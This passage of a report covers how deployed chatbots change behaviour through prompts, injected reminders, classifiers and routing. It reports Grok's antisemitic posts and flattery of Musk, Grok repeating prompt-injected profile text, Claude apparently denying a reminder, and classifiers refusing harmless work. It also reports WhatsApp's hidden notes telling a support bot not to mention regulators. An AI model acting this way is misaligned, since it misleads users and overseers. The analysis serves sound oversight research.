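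On 8 July, Grok claimed that a woman in a screenshot owned an X account, under the name Steinberg, that had mocked children killed in the Texas floods. It added an antisemitic remark about the surname, and when users asked what it meant, it replied with stereotypes about Jews. The same day, in the comments on a post by Andrew Torba, the founder of the social network Gab, a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem", meaning Jews. Grok accepted the premise that Jews were a problem and named Hitler. When a user asked why, it described the methods of the Holocaust.

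Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the posts contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for, so users' prompts do not explain all of the posts.

xAI deleted the appended block, simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, and tested the whole system again. It also said that it had restructured the system to prevent further abuse and added monitoring and checks before release.

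The episode tested promises xAI had made less than two months earlier, in May. The company had promised to review employees' prompt edits, but this text arrived through a code update, and xAI didn't say whether the review covered such updates. Publishing the prompts didn't help either, because the public copy did not contain the appended block, and Hansen and others could only point to the edit they could see. xAI had also promised round-the-clock monitoring. The update went live at 11 PM Pacific time, and xAI says it noticed the replies in the morning. It switched the bot off at 3:13 PM, at least three hours later.

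### Four explanations for one day

NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the posts to the public edit, as many outsiders did. The timing suggests that the edit doesn't fully explain them. The line on "politically incorrect" claims had been public for about 31 hours before the code update, and the worst replies came after the update. A similar line was also in Grok 4's prompt in mid-July, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*, but there was no second outburst on that scale. The public line may still have made the replies worse, because both sets of instructions were probably active for at least part of 8 July and the line resembles one of the three passages that xAI blamed.

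xAI's own explanation, the code path, fits the timing best. It accounts for the sudden deterioration on Tuesday and for the fact that, by xAI's account, no other service built on Grok's models had the problem. Most of it is impossible to check from outside. xAI published no results from its ablations, and many of the posts are gone. Outsiders could check some of the wording. The "extremely skeptical" phrase in the block matches a prompt that xAI had published in May, which supports the claim that the text was old. The line about offending people is a different matter. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for it in the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it. It may date from before May, or xAI may have used it without publishing it.

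On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. This fits xAI's account, since a bot instructed to match its users will seem compliant. But Musk left out that xAI had instructed Grok to behave this way, and his explanation can't explain the unprompted posts.

Three days later Musk said that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level." Maginative (2025) prints the remark next to xAI's earlier statement that the cause was independent of the underlying model. Both statements can be true. The instructions (I) changed on Monday night, which explains why the posts appeared when they did. The weights (W) had not changed, but they held what the model had learned from the internet, including the antisemitic memes it now repeated. Patrick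 Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, similarly told NPR that the new instructions seemed to encourage the model to reproduce toxic material of the kind found in its training data.

On Tuesday evening, the Grok account posted another explanation, attributing the posts to "an earlier model iteration", which contradicts xAI's later statement. xAI also published its apology through the Grok account, so readers can't always tell whether a person or the model wrote a post there.

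### What the published prompts did

The New York Times tested how xAI's published system prompts affected Grok's answers without relying on Grok's or xAI's own accounts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with the system prompts that xAI had published on different dates, so that differences between the sets of answers would come mainly from the prompts.

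One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it answered that data associated the left with more violent incidents. With the 8 July prompt, Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite". With the 11 July prompt, it called this idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

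By 11 July the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, mostly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so the shift to the left was presumably unwelcome. xAI evidently had only loose control over the direction of the answers when it changed the wording of a prompt.

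The Times also tried a version of Grok for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, which suggests that the public bot's slant came largely from its prompt.

The test has gaps. If xAI had updated the model since May, the replay would show what the old prompts did to newer weights, which may differ from what users saw at the time. The questions also reached the model without a thread of posts from X. And the reporters could test only prompts that xAI had published, so they could not recreate the 16 hours in July. (How well the public copies matched the live prompts is a separate question.)

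Some changes followed a public complaint from Musk. According to WUSF (2025), a public radio station in Florida, Grok once named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates. The sequence suggests a deliberate edit but does not show which part of the product xAI changed.

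### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Users found a problem in the new Grok 4 model that no bad instruction had caused. When asked to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison reproduced this. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*, an Ars Technica article, reports that the search returned 10 web pages and 19 posts and that Grok answered "Israel". The results varied, and another user saw Grok search for its own earlier positions and answer "Palestine".

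The wording of a question also affected Grok's reply. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), a question that began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you" produced a longer reply with a range of sources and arguments on each side. Grok did not search for Musk when asked about the best type of mango.

The system prompt instructed the model to use sources representing all parties on controversial topics, and it didn't mention consulting Musk. Willison thought the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so treated his views as a guide to its own. According to xAI's similar explanation, given later, when the model was asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company.

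The logged search queries are much better evidence than Grok's statements about its prompt, because users could see them and several people got the same kind of query. Grok's written reasons for searching are less reliable, because they are generated text like the rest of the reply.

xAI treated the habit with words. Around 13 July it added a note to the prompt saying that following its developers' public statements was not the policy it wanted, and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works." On 15 July it announced a further edit. Willison (2025), in *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently*, found the new line on GitHub. It required answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI."

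A second edit dealt with an aftereffect of the events of 8 July. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. The new text told the model to avoid searching for or trusting outside sources about its identity. xAI later added "even when asked", perhaps because the first wording had not been enough.

Outsiders could read these edits, but xAI published no before-and-after measurements, so the claim that they worked rests on the company's word. xAI also promised to fix the model itself, which suggests that it saw the edits as a stopgap. OpenAI had similarly edited GPT-4o's prompt first and then replaced the weights.

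### Flattery and profile text

In November 2025 Grok began to praise Elon Musk excessively. When asked whether it would have picked Peyton Manning, Ryan Leaf or Musk as quarterback in the 1998 NFL draft, it chose Musk "without hesitation". AI News' *Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone, except Shohei Ohtani* (2025) dates the posts to the week xAI released Grok 4.1. The posts later disappeared from X.

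Musk said that users had manipulated Grok through "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to draw out bad answers. Some of the questions clearly were designed that way, since people competed to get the most absurd compliment. But The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler-loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* points out that many were open-ended. PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best* describes a reply with an unfilled blank, "data shows [relevant fact if known]", where the evidence for a claim about Musk should have been. That looks like a template for praise, but a model can also produce such a blank without being told to.

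The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports that the flattery seemed to occur only on X. In the private chatbot, Grok responded that the basketball player LeBron James has a much better physique than Musk. This suggests that the flattery came from the X bot's instructions or context rather than the model's weights, although a single comparison can't settle it. xAI had also updated its published prompts three days earlier. The cause remains uncertain because the new model and new prompts came in the same week, and xAI gave no explanation beyond Musk's remark.

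Odd replies can have causes other than instructions. In August 2026, users reported nonsensical answers from Grok. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes them to a technical glitch. xAI said its services were operational.

Earlier that month, users had placed text in their X profiles that Grok then repeated in its replies, including a false accusation of a serious crime against Musk and a call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes the replies to prompt injection, in which a model treats text it was only supposed to read as an instruction to follow. That explanation came from Grok, so it is weak evidence on its own, but the match between the profiles and the replies supports it. This could have happened without any edits by xAI, because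 users could change the bot's behavior by changing the text it received with a question.

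## What do providers add to a conversation after it has begun?

Providers inject reminders into conversations, and the user usually sees only the reply. X users also changed Grok's replies by putting text in their profiles.

Providers can add instructions to a conversation after it has begun. Suppose someone is discussing a homemade theory of gravity with a chatbot and asks, in the fortieth message, whether the latest page is convincing. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the app sends the earlier messages again along with the new one. It first checks for a condition, such as a conversation above a certain length. If the condition holds, the app attaches a stored paragraph that the user didn't write, such as an instruction to point out errors and skip the praise, and the model answers the conversation with that paragraph included. With the forty-first message, the app can send the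 paragraph again as part of the history or leave it out.

### Triggers and placement

Providers can add a message when a conversation grows long or when a classifier labels the user's message as possibly harmful. In an agent's session, an event can also trigger a message. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a guide for developers, gives examples such as a file that changed on disk, a user who switched on automatic approval, and a token budget that is running low. A harness can also add a note after each batch of tool results, for instance to remind the agent that the user hasn't heard from it in a while. These messages can also withdraw a tool or change the reasoning effort, so the tools and settings may differ from one reply to the next.

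Cost is one reason to put reminders at the end of a conversation. Providers store the work a model has done on the beginning of a conversation and reuse it for the next message, a technique called prompt caching. This works only if the beginning is exactly the same, byte for byte. The tool list and the system prompt come first, so adding a sentence to the system prompt forces the model to process everything after it again. Adding the sentence at the end of the conversation avoids this because the earlier text stays the same.

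But if the software puts the reminder inside the user's message, it carries the user's label. According to Anthropic, Claude follows instructions placed there but treats them as the end user's, and system instructions take precedence in a conflict. Users can also forge a reminder by typing similar text, and the model has no certain way to distinguish a forged reminder from a real one.

Anthropic has since let developers add a message with the system label partway through a conversation. It outranks the user's messages and, from then on, the original system prompt. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's guide, *Mid-conversation system messages*, lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the only model that supports these messages. By November the list included Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several others. A guide of the same name from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the messages don't appear in the model's response.

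Labeling a message as a system message doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, so it advises developers to state what has changed and avoid phrases like "ignore what the user said". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may also ignore a system message that directly follows a tool result, because their training against prompt injection leads them to treat text in that position as a possible attack. A reminder placed there can therefore work on one Claude model and fail on another.

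### The reminders Anthropic names

The published prompts for the Claude apps list the reminders by name. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a page with Russian labels and English prompt text, names six in a prompt dated 9 June 2026:

- image_reminder
- cyber_warning
- system_warning
- ethics_reminder
- ip_reminder
- long_conversation_reminder

Anthropic may send Claude a reminder "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". The prompt explains only the last reminder it names, which Anthropic appends to the person's message to help Claude keep to its instructions over long conversations. The other names suggest their subjects ("ip" is presumably intellectual property), but the prompt doesn't include the text of any reminder.

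The prompt also tells Claude that Anthropic may add the long-conversation reminder to a user's message, and that Claude should follow it where relevant and otherwise carry on normally. Because users can write tags that claim to come from Anthropic, the prompt tells Claude to be cautious about tagged text in a user's message. Real reminders never loosen Claude's restrictions. That rule helps expose a forged permission, but it is less useful against a forged warning that makes Claude refuse something harmless.

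In October 2025, Anthropic's published prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 mentioned only the long-conversation reminder. By April 2026, its published prompt for Opus 4.7 listed all six. Some of the additions probably existed before Anthropic disclosed them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in his October 2025 essay *AI craziness mitigation efforts* that the Claude app also inserted text when it flagged a chat as potentially harmful.

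*Evolution of Claude system prompts*, a comparison from spring 2026, lists the section on reminders as unchanged since Anthropic introduced it. This is weak evidence that the reminders stayed the same, because Anthropic could rewrite a reminder, or make it appear earlier in a conversation, without changing the published prompt. An unannounced edit like this could change Claude's behavior without a new model version.

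### Complaints about the long-conversation reminder

Some users saw the long-conversation reminder because Claude repeated it in its thinking, the intermediate reasoning that the app displays. Fitzgerald quotes several passages from it in *The Long Conversation Problem*. One tells Claude never to start a reply by calling a question or idea good, great or fascinating. Another tells it to evaluate theories critically, and a third tells it to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality.

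Fitzgerald argues that the reminder makes Claude switch from collaborating to criticizing midway through the work and makes users feel watched. The reminder appears whatever the conversation is about, so an expert in a productive discussion gets the same treatment as someone with a delusion. One user he quotes said every long conversation with Claude had turned into a discussion of how annoying the reminders were.

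The text he quotes is probably at least partly real. The passage on mania and psychosis matches a line in the October 2025 system prompts word for word. But a model could have copied that line from its system prompt, so the match doesn't prove that a reminder contained it. The match also weakens the claim that the reminder reprograms Claude partway through a conversation, because models with those prompts had that instruction from the first message. The passages on praise and critical evaluation are not in the October prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. If those models received the reminder as he quotes it, they got new instructions partway through.

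Anthropic's stated reason for the reminder, in the October prompts, is that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". That fits earlier research in which models struggled with complex constraints in longer dialogues. These particular instructions are also worth repeating because a model may have slipped into agreement after forty friendly messages about a theory of gravity, which is most harmful to a user who is losing touch with reality. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* explains the company's general approach to conversations about suicide and self-harm, which combines training and product measures, including guidance in the system prompt, but it does not defend the reminder.

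Mowshowitz also thought the insertions were a bad strategy because they damage trust between the user and the model. He argued that if a company is too suspicious of a chat to let it continue normally, it should end the chat. He also objected to wording that called sexual content "unethical" when it was merely against policy. In the same month, Anthropic gave Claude a memory feature, with instructions to prevent users from becoming emotionally dependent on Claude. Mowshowitz guessed that the company feared a repeat of the unhealthy attachments some users had formed to GPT-4o, and he considered the instructions unnecessary for a model that flattered users much less. He acknowledged that he might be wrong, since insiders know more, and said the matter was not a disaster.

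The two critics want different things. Fitzgerald wants providers to build safety measures into training or hide them from users, and to offer clear information and a way to opt out where behavior has to change. If the reminder were hidden, users would notice a colder tone without knowing why. Neither critic measured how much the reminder changes replies. Someone could test this by sending one long conversation to the same model many times, with and without the reminder.

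It is unclear whether Anthropic revised the reminder after the complaints. The system prompt's description of it became milder, changing from a mention that the model "may forget" to a statement that the reminder "helps Claude keep its instructions", but this does not show whether the reminder's own text changed. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders* reports that many users began receiving the reminders again in 2026, after Anthropic updated a page on safeguards. The post is weak evidence because it gives no count and is written in the voice of a chatbot, which could not have observed other people's conversations.

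Users can also suspect that a provider has added a reminder when it hasn't. In spring 2026, Claude kept telling people to go to sleep, sometimes at 8:30 in the morning. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes theories that Anthropic had added the behavior to protect users' wellbeing or to save computing power. An Anthropic employee called it a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models, which suggests that the behavior came from the model's weights.

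### Does Claude deny receiving reminders?

*The First Rule of Ethics Reminders* (usize, 2026) describes an attempt to detect text inserted into a conversation with Claude Opus 4.7. usize, a developer who works on software that filters and rewrites text on its way to a model, sent the question "How are you?" with its letters reversed, hoping an automated filter would flag it as suspicious. Claude's displayed thinking included the sentence "The ethics reminder seems to have triggered automatically, but there's nothing harmful here." When usize asked about the reminder in a follow-up message with scrambled letters, Claude replied that there was no such reminder. A second session gave the same result.

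Next, usize showed Claude a screenshot of its own thinking. Claude replied "Ah, got me! :D" and discussed its system prompt, but also suggested that it had imagined the reminder. In another attempt, usize asked for the reminder's exact text. According to Claude's thinking, the reminder said not to make users aware of it. When usize pointed out that Claude had leaked part of the reminder, the chat ended. After that, the app moved every similar test from Opus 4.7 to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

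One explanation is that the app inserted a reminder with an instruction to keep it secret, and Claude obeyed. The only evidence for that instruction is Claude's thinking, which is weak evidence for the same reason that Grok's statements about its prompt are.

The app may also have removed the reminder after one turn, as usize suspected at the time. Claude would then have received the reminder with the first message but not with the second, and its denial would have accurately described its input. An app that assembles the conversation afresh for every request can leave out a paragraph without any special feature. Anthropic's guide for developers now also describes a way to mark a system message so that the model stops receiving its text once a later user message arrives, but that option dates from August 2026, three months after the experiment, and in June the system channel didn't support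 Opus 4.7.

A third explanation is that there was no reminder. The copy of the post on the LessWrong forum, *The first rule of ethics reminders*, opens with the caveat that the tests ran on one account without a controlled replication, and that confabulation (made-up but plausible text) is a real alternative. usize notes in favor of a real reminder that Claude mentioned it before anyone asked. But the system prompt for Opus 4.7 already included the name "ethics_reminder" and the fact that a classifier can trigger it, so a model given that prompt and a strange, reversed message could easily generate a sentence about an ethics reminder.

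The switch to Sonnet 4 is better evidence, since a model can't reroute its own traffic. It suggests that an automated system had flagged the messages or the account, but it doesn't suggest that this system also inserted text. The end of the chat is harder to interpret. According to usize, the surrounding system ended it, but the prompt for Fable 5 mentions a tool that lets Claude end a conversation itself, and Opus 4.7 may have had one too.

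The most useful test would have been a control with a false name. If Claude had also confirmed and then denied a "reversed text reminder", which almost certainly doesn't exist, confabulation would have been a much more likely explanation. usize tried this, but the app had already begun to switch models. After Claude read a draft of the post, its thinking again treated the original reminder as real, but the draft had suggested that idea. The experiment therefore can't show that Claude knowingly concealed anything. Someone could repeat it from several new accounts, with false names mixed in from the start.

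### WhatsApp's hidden notes

Instructions can also reach a chatbot through documents. When a customer asks a support bot a question, its software may look up relevant help pages and add them to the context. A note on one of those pages affects only conversations about the page's subject, and editing the page can change the bot's answers while its main system prompt stays the same.

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, seems to have stored notes in this way. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, reports finding them on 8 October 2026. His company, Redact, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools for deleting personal data. It collected all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help center and found 102 blocks of hidden text on 80 of them. Browsers received the blocks with the page but didn't display them. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp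 help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, notes that the blocks were near an element named "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude", where LLM stands for large language model.

Most of the notes were harmless, but two were different. The harmless examples in Cornelißen (2026), *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, referred customers to other support channels or explained that refunds for WhatsApp Plus go through the app store.

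The first note was on the page about deleting an account. Users can do this only in the app, on their main phone and with a working number, so someone who has lost the phone or the number cannot delete their account. The note instructed the bot to explain that WhatsApp deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and inactive ones after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. It also included the instruction "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority" and told the bot not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually.

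The second note, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied when a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. It instructed the bot not to cite WhatsApp's terms or privacy policy, comment on the company's liability, or refer to privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR, even if the user brought them up. The bot could tell users to consult a qualified legal professional.

WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug, since fixed, had made them appear in the pages. A spokesperson quoted by Saltman said the company wants its support bots to help people use WhatsApp and avoid giving legal advice.

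That reasonably explains much of the second note, since a bot that misreads a law or admits liability could harm both the customer and the company. It explains the first note less well, because telling a locked-out customer that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp itself tells users in its privacy policy for Europe that they can complain to one.

Redact isn't the only source for the wording. The Internet Archive's 9 October copy of the account page contains the note, but its 18 October copy doesn't. InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of WIRED's report, says that the magazine's journalists checked the archived code themselves and that Meta removed the notes after the journalists asked about them. Saltman last saw the two notes on 15 October and found all 102 blocks gone early on 18 October. The total of 102 comes from Redact's own copies.

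Under OpenAI's Model Spec, instructions that a model finds in documents or other text from tools normally have no authority. Mowshowitz reported that in October 2025 the company clarified when a model may treat such text as having implicit authority. Its example was AGENTS.md files, in which programmers leave guidance for coding agents. Programmers usually write these files, not OpenAI, but an agent that opens one during a task receives new instructions much as it would if the provider had added them.

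It isn't clear how long WhatsApp's notes had been in use, how the bot received them, or whether other companies' AI systems read them too. The copies of the pages don't include any of the bot's conversations, so they can't show how often it followed the notes. WhatsApp said the bug was that the notes appeared on public pages, and its quoted statements don't mention any change to the bot's instructions. If the bot still receives the same notes by another route, outsiders can no longer read them.

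## How do filters, routing and policy edits change what users receive?

When a classifier flags a message in a Claude chat, Anthropic's software may add a reminder to the conversation, stop the reply, or send the request to a different model. A provider can change these filters and routes overnight.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier scores text, for example with a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. The provider chooses a threshold, and text that scores below it passes. If the score is higher, the software can block the reply, rewrite the request before the model receives it, or send the request to another model.

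An input classifier scores the user's request, and an output classifier scores the model's reply. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier that scores the two together, because some replies look harmless until one knows the question. It checks the request first, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model generates it, so it can cut off an answer mid-sentence. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks for Claude Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

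Running a large classifier on every message takes a lot of compute, so providers often use two classifiers. The first needs little compute and screens all traffic, passing suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one, which makes the decision. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Google DeepMind's design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) sets two thresholds on the first classifier's score and sends only the cases between them to a language model that needs more compute. Moving the thresholds further apart uses more compute because more cases go to the language model.

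An earlier version of Anthropic's system refused 0.38% of real traffic, or 3,800 requests per million. The final version in the paper flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or 500 per million, and testers found it harder to defeat.

### What happens when the threshold moves

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests in a day, and 500 of them are harmful. These numbers are invented, but a share of 0.05% is realistic for a rare problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the same figure for messages that contain signs of suicidal thoughts.

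The provider can set the threshold at 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. At 0.9 the classifier catches 60% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.02% of the harmless ones. At 0.8 it catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.1%, and at 0.5 it catches 95% and wrongly flags 1%.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
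| 0.9 | 300 | 200 | about 200 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 400 | 100 | about 1,000 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 475 | 25 | about 10,000 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 blocks 75 more harmful requests and refuses about 9,000 more harmless ones, or 120 for each extra harmful request blocked. That might be worthwhile when the harm is severe, such as help with a biological weapon, but it would be absurd for swearing.

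At 0.5, about 19 out of 20 refused users have done nothing wrong, even though the classifier correctly identifies 99% of harmless requests. This is because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A provider that wants fewer errors of both kinds has to improve the classifier. Anthropic did this for Fable 5, which it had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should catch, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests went to a weaker model about 85% less often. The announcement describes no change to Fable 5 itself, but a user asking about a blood test would now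 usually get an answer from Fable 5 instead of the weaker model.

Anthropic didn't publish how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers missed. It says only that it verified the new one still generally triggers on harmful research and on dual-use research, which can help or harm. So outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from more accurate classification and how much from a more permissive boundary.

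### ChatGPT's safety routing

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking. This would happen regardless of which model the user had picked. OpenAI said it was doing this because reasoning models follow its safety guidelines more consistently.

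Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies seemed to come from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI had started testing a safety router triggered by "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The router worked message by message, so a conversation could switch to another model for one reply and then switch back.

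The Decoder pointed out that this trigger was broader than the one OpenAI had announced. Its article also describes a technical review by a user called Lex, in which harmless emotional messages and questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness often went to a stricter model that users had identified as "gpt-5-chat-safety". This evidence comes from users and doesn't include a count of how often it happened, but others reported similar results and Turley's wording is consistent with it.

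The app did not announce the switch. Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but a user had to suspect a switch before asking. Because the router handled each message separately, the question could also go to a different model from the one that had written the puzzling reply. If questions about the chatbot itself trigger the router, asking could cause a switch.

On 3 October OpenAI changed where it routed sensitive messages sent to non-reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, these messages would now go to GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, because the company had trained it to handle distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. That entry is the first mention of safety routing in the notes, about a month after the blog post and at least several days after the tests began. A user who sent GPT-4o the same sad message in late September and in mid-October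 could have received replies from two different models, neither of them GPT-4o.

Paying subscribers were especially angry. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one who called the model menu "basically UI theater". Nield compares their experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house without children, and notes that users could not turn the routing off.

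### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it announced that requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's output to train a competitor) would go to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and that users would be told every time. The app shows a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

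Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected organizations, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards removed. On tests of skills such as writing software exploits, Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8. The system card, a safety document Anthropic published with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that Fable 5 gets this result because the classifiers keep routing the work to Opus 4.8. In the expression `F(M(W, I, C, T, S))`, W is the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the filters and routing account for the difference in their scores.

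*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or routed them to Opus 4.8. A benchmark score for "Fable 5" could therefore combine results from two models, in proportions that depend on the topics of the questions.

The proportions also changed over the summer:

| Date in 2026 | Change to Fable 5's safeguards |
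|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with visible switching to Opus 4.8 on three topics and hidden limits on a fourth |
| 10 June | Anthropic says it will make the hidden limits visible |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns after its suspension with a new cybersecurity classifier, which flags more harmless coding requests |
| 6 August | A retrained biology classifier sharply reduces switching; flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5 |

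Anthropic introduced the July classifier in response to a report that Amazon researchers had got past the cybersecurity safeguards. The company says the new version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledges that it also interferes with ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model. With that margin, the classifiers block a large fraction of low-risk security work, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find, although Anthropic says it would prefer to allow many of these requests.

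These were dated, public changes, but smaller ones may have gone unrecorded. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch, the app moved the question to a weaker model. When the writer asked again later that week, Fable 5 answered normally. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier in between, or the first result may have been a fluke, and two tries at one question aren't enough to tell which.

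Two customers can also get different treatment for the same request. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 now have a similar fallback, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is factoring "a range of account trust signals" into their safeguards. Classifier updates can also reach other companies' clouds later than Anthropic's own apps.

### Limits that users couldn't see

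The fourth topic at Fable 5's launch was the development of advanced AI models, including the systems used to train them. Here Anthropic chose a different method. According to the passage of the system card that Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces, Fable 5 would still answer flagged requests, but less effectively, and the user would not be told. The listed methods were:

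- rewriting the prompt
- steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity while it runs
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights, often added to a model whose original weights stay fixed

With the third method, some requests to Fable 5 could have run on slightly different weights from the rest. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

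Researchers found the passage in the 319-page document within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same.

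By the end of the next day Anthropic had reversed the policy and apologized. It would now visibly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it did for cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation, which makes unusually clear why a company might hide a filter. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. A hidden one can be narrower, which let Anthropic ship quickly with very few false positives. The company decided this had been "the wrong tradeoff".

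The figure of 0.03% is too low a measure of the problem because it leaves out the many people whose requests the classifier never flagged. If they got a poor answer about training a model, they too had to wonder whether the question was hard or Anthropic had weakened the reply.

### A rule about song lyrics

Companies can also change what a product may do by editing its written rules. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2 September 2026), Willison compared Anthropic's published prompts for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The newer prompt contained a long section on copyright. Claude must not reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books, even in part, and after declining, it must also refuse narrower versions of the request for the rest of the conversation. Songs and poems first published before 1929 are allowed, but Claude has to rely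 on its own knowledge of the publication date.

The rule appeared within days of the news that two music publishers, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, were suing Anthropic for training on databases of lyrics. Willison suspected from the timing that the lawsuit prompted the rule, but he cites no explanation from Anthropic. The lawsuit doesn't obviously explain the next part of the section, which forbids drawing well-known characters and logos. Willison guessed that this part was added because Claude had become good enough at drawing with code for it to matter.

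The prompt includes an example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude is supposed to decline, because that describes the video-game character Sonic, and offer a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison typed in the parent's request and got the example's reply almost word for word, including the axolotl. This shows that the new text can determine an answer almost exactly, at least when a request matches the example. He didn't run the same test on lyrics.

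The edit came with a new model name, so it wasn't an unversioned change. But someone whose request for a chorus worked on Fable 5 and failed on Fable 5.1 could wrongly blame the new model, when the reason may be a paragraph in the app's prompt. That prompt doesn't apply to the API, so a developer using Fable 5.1 there might get a different answer.

### Grok's image restrictions

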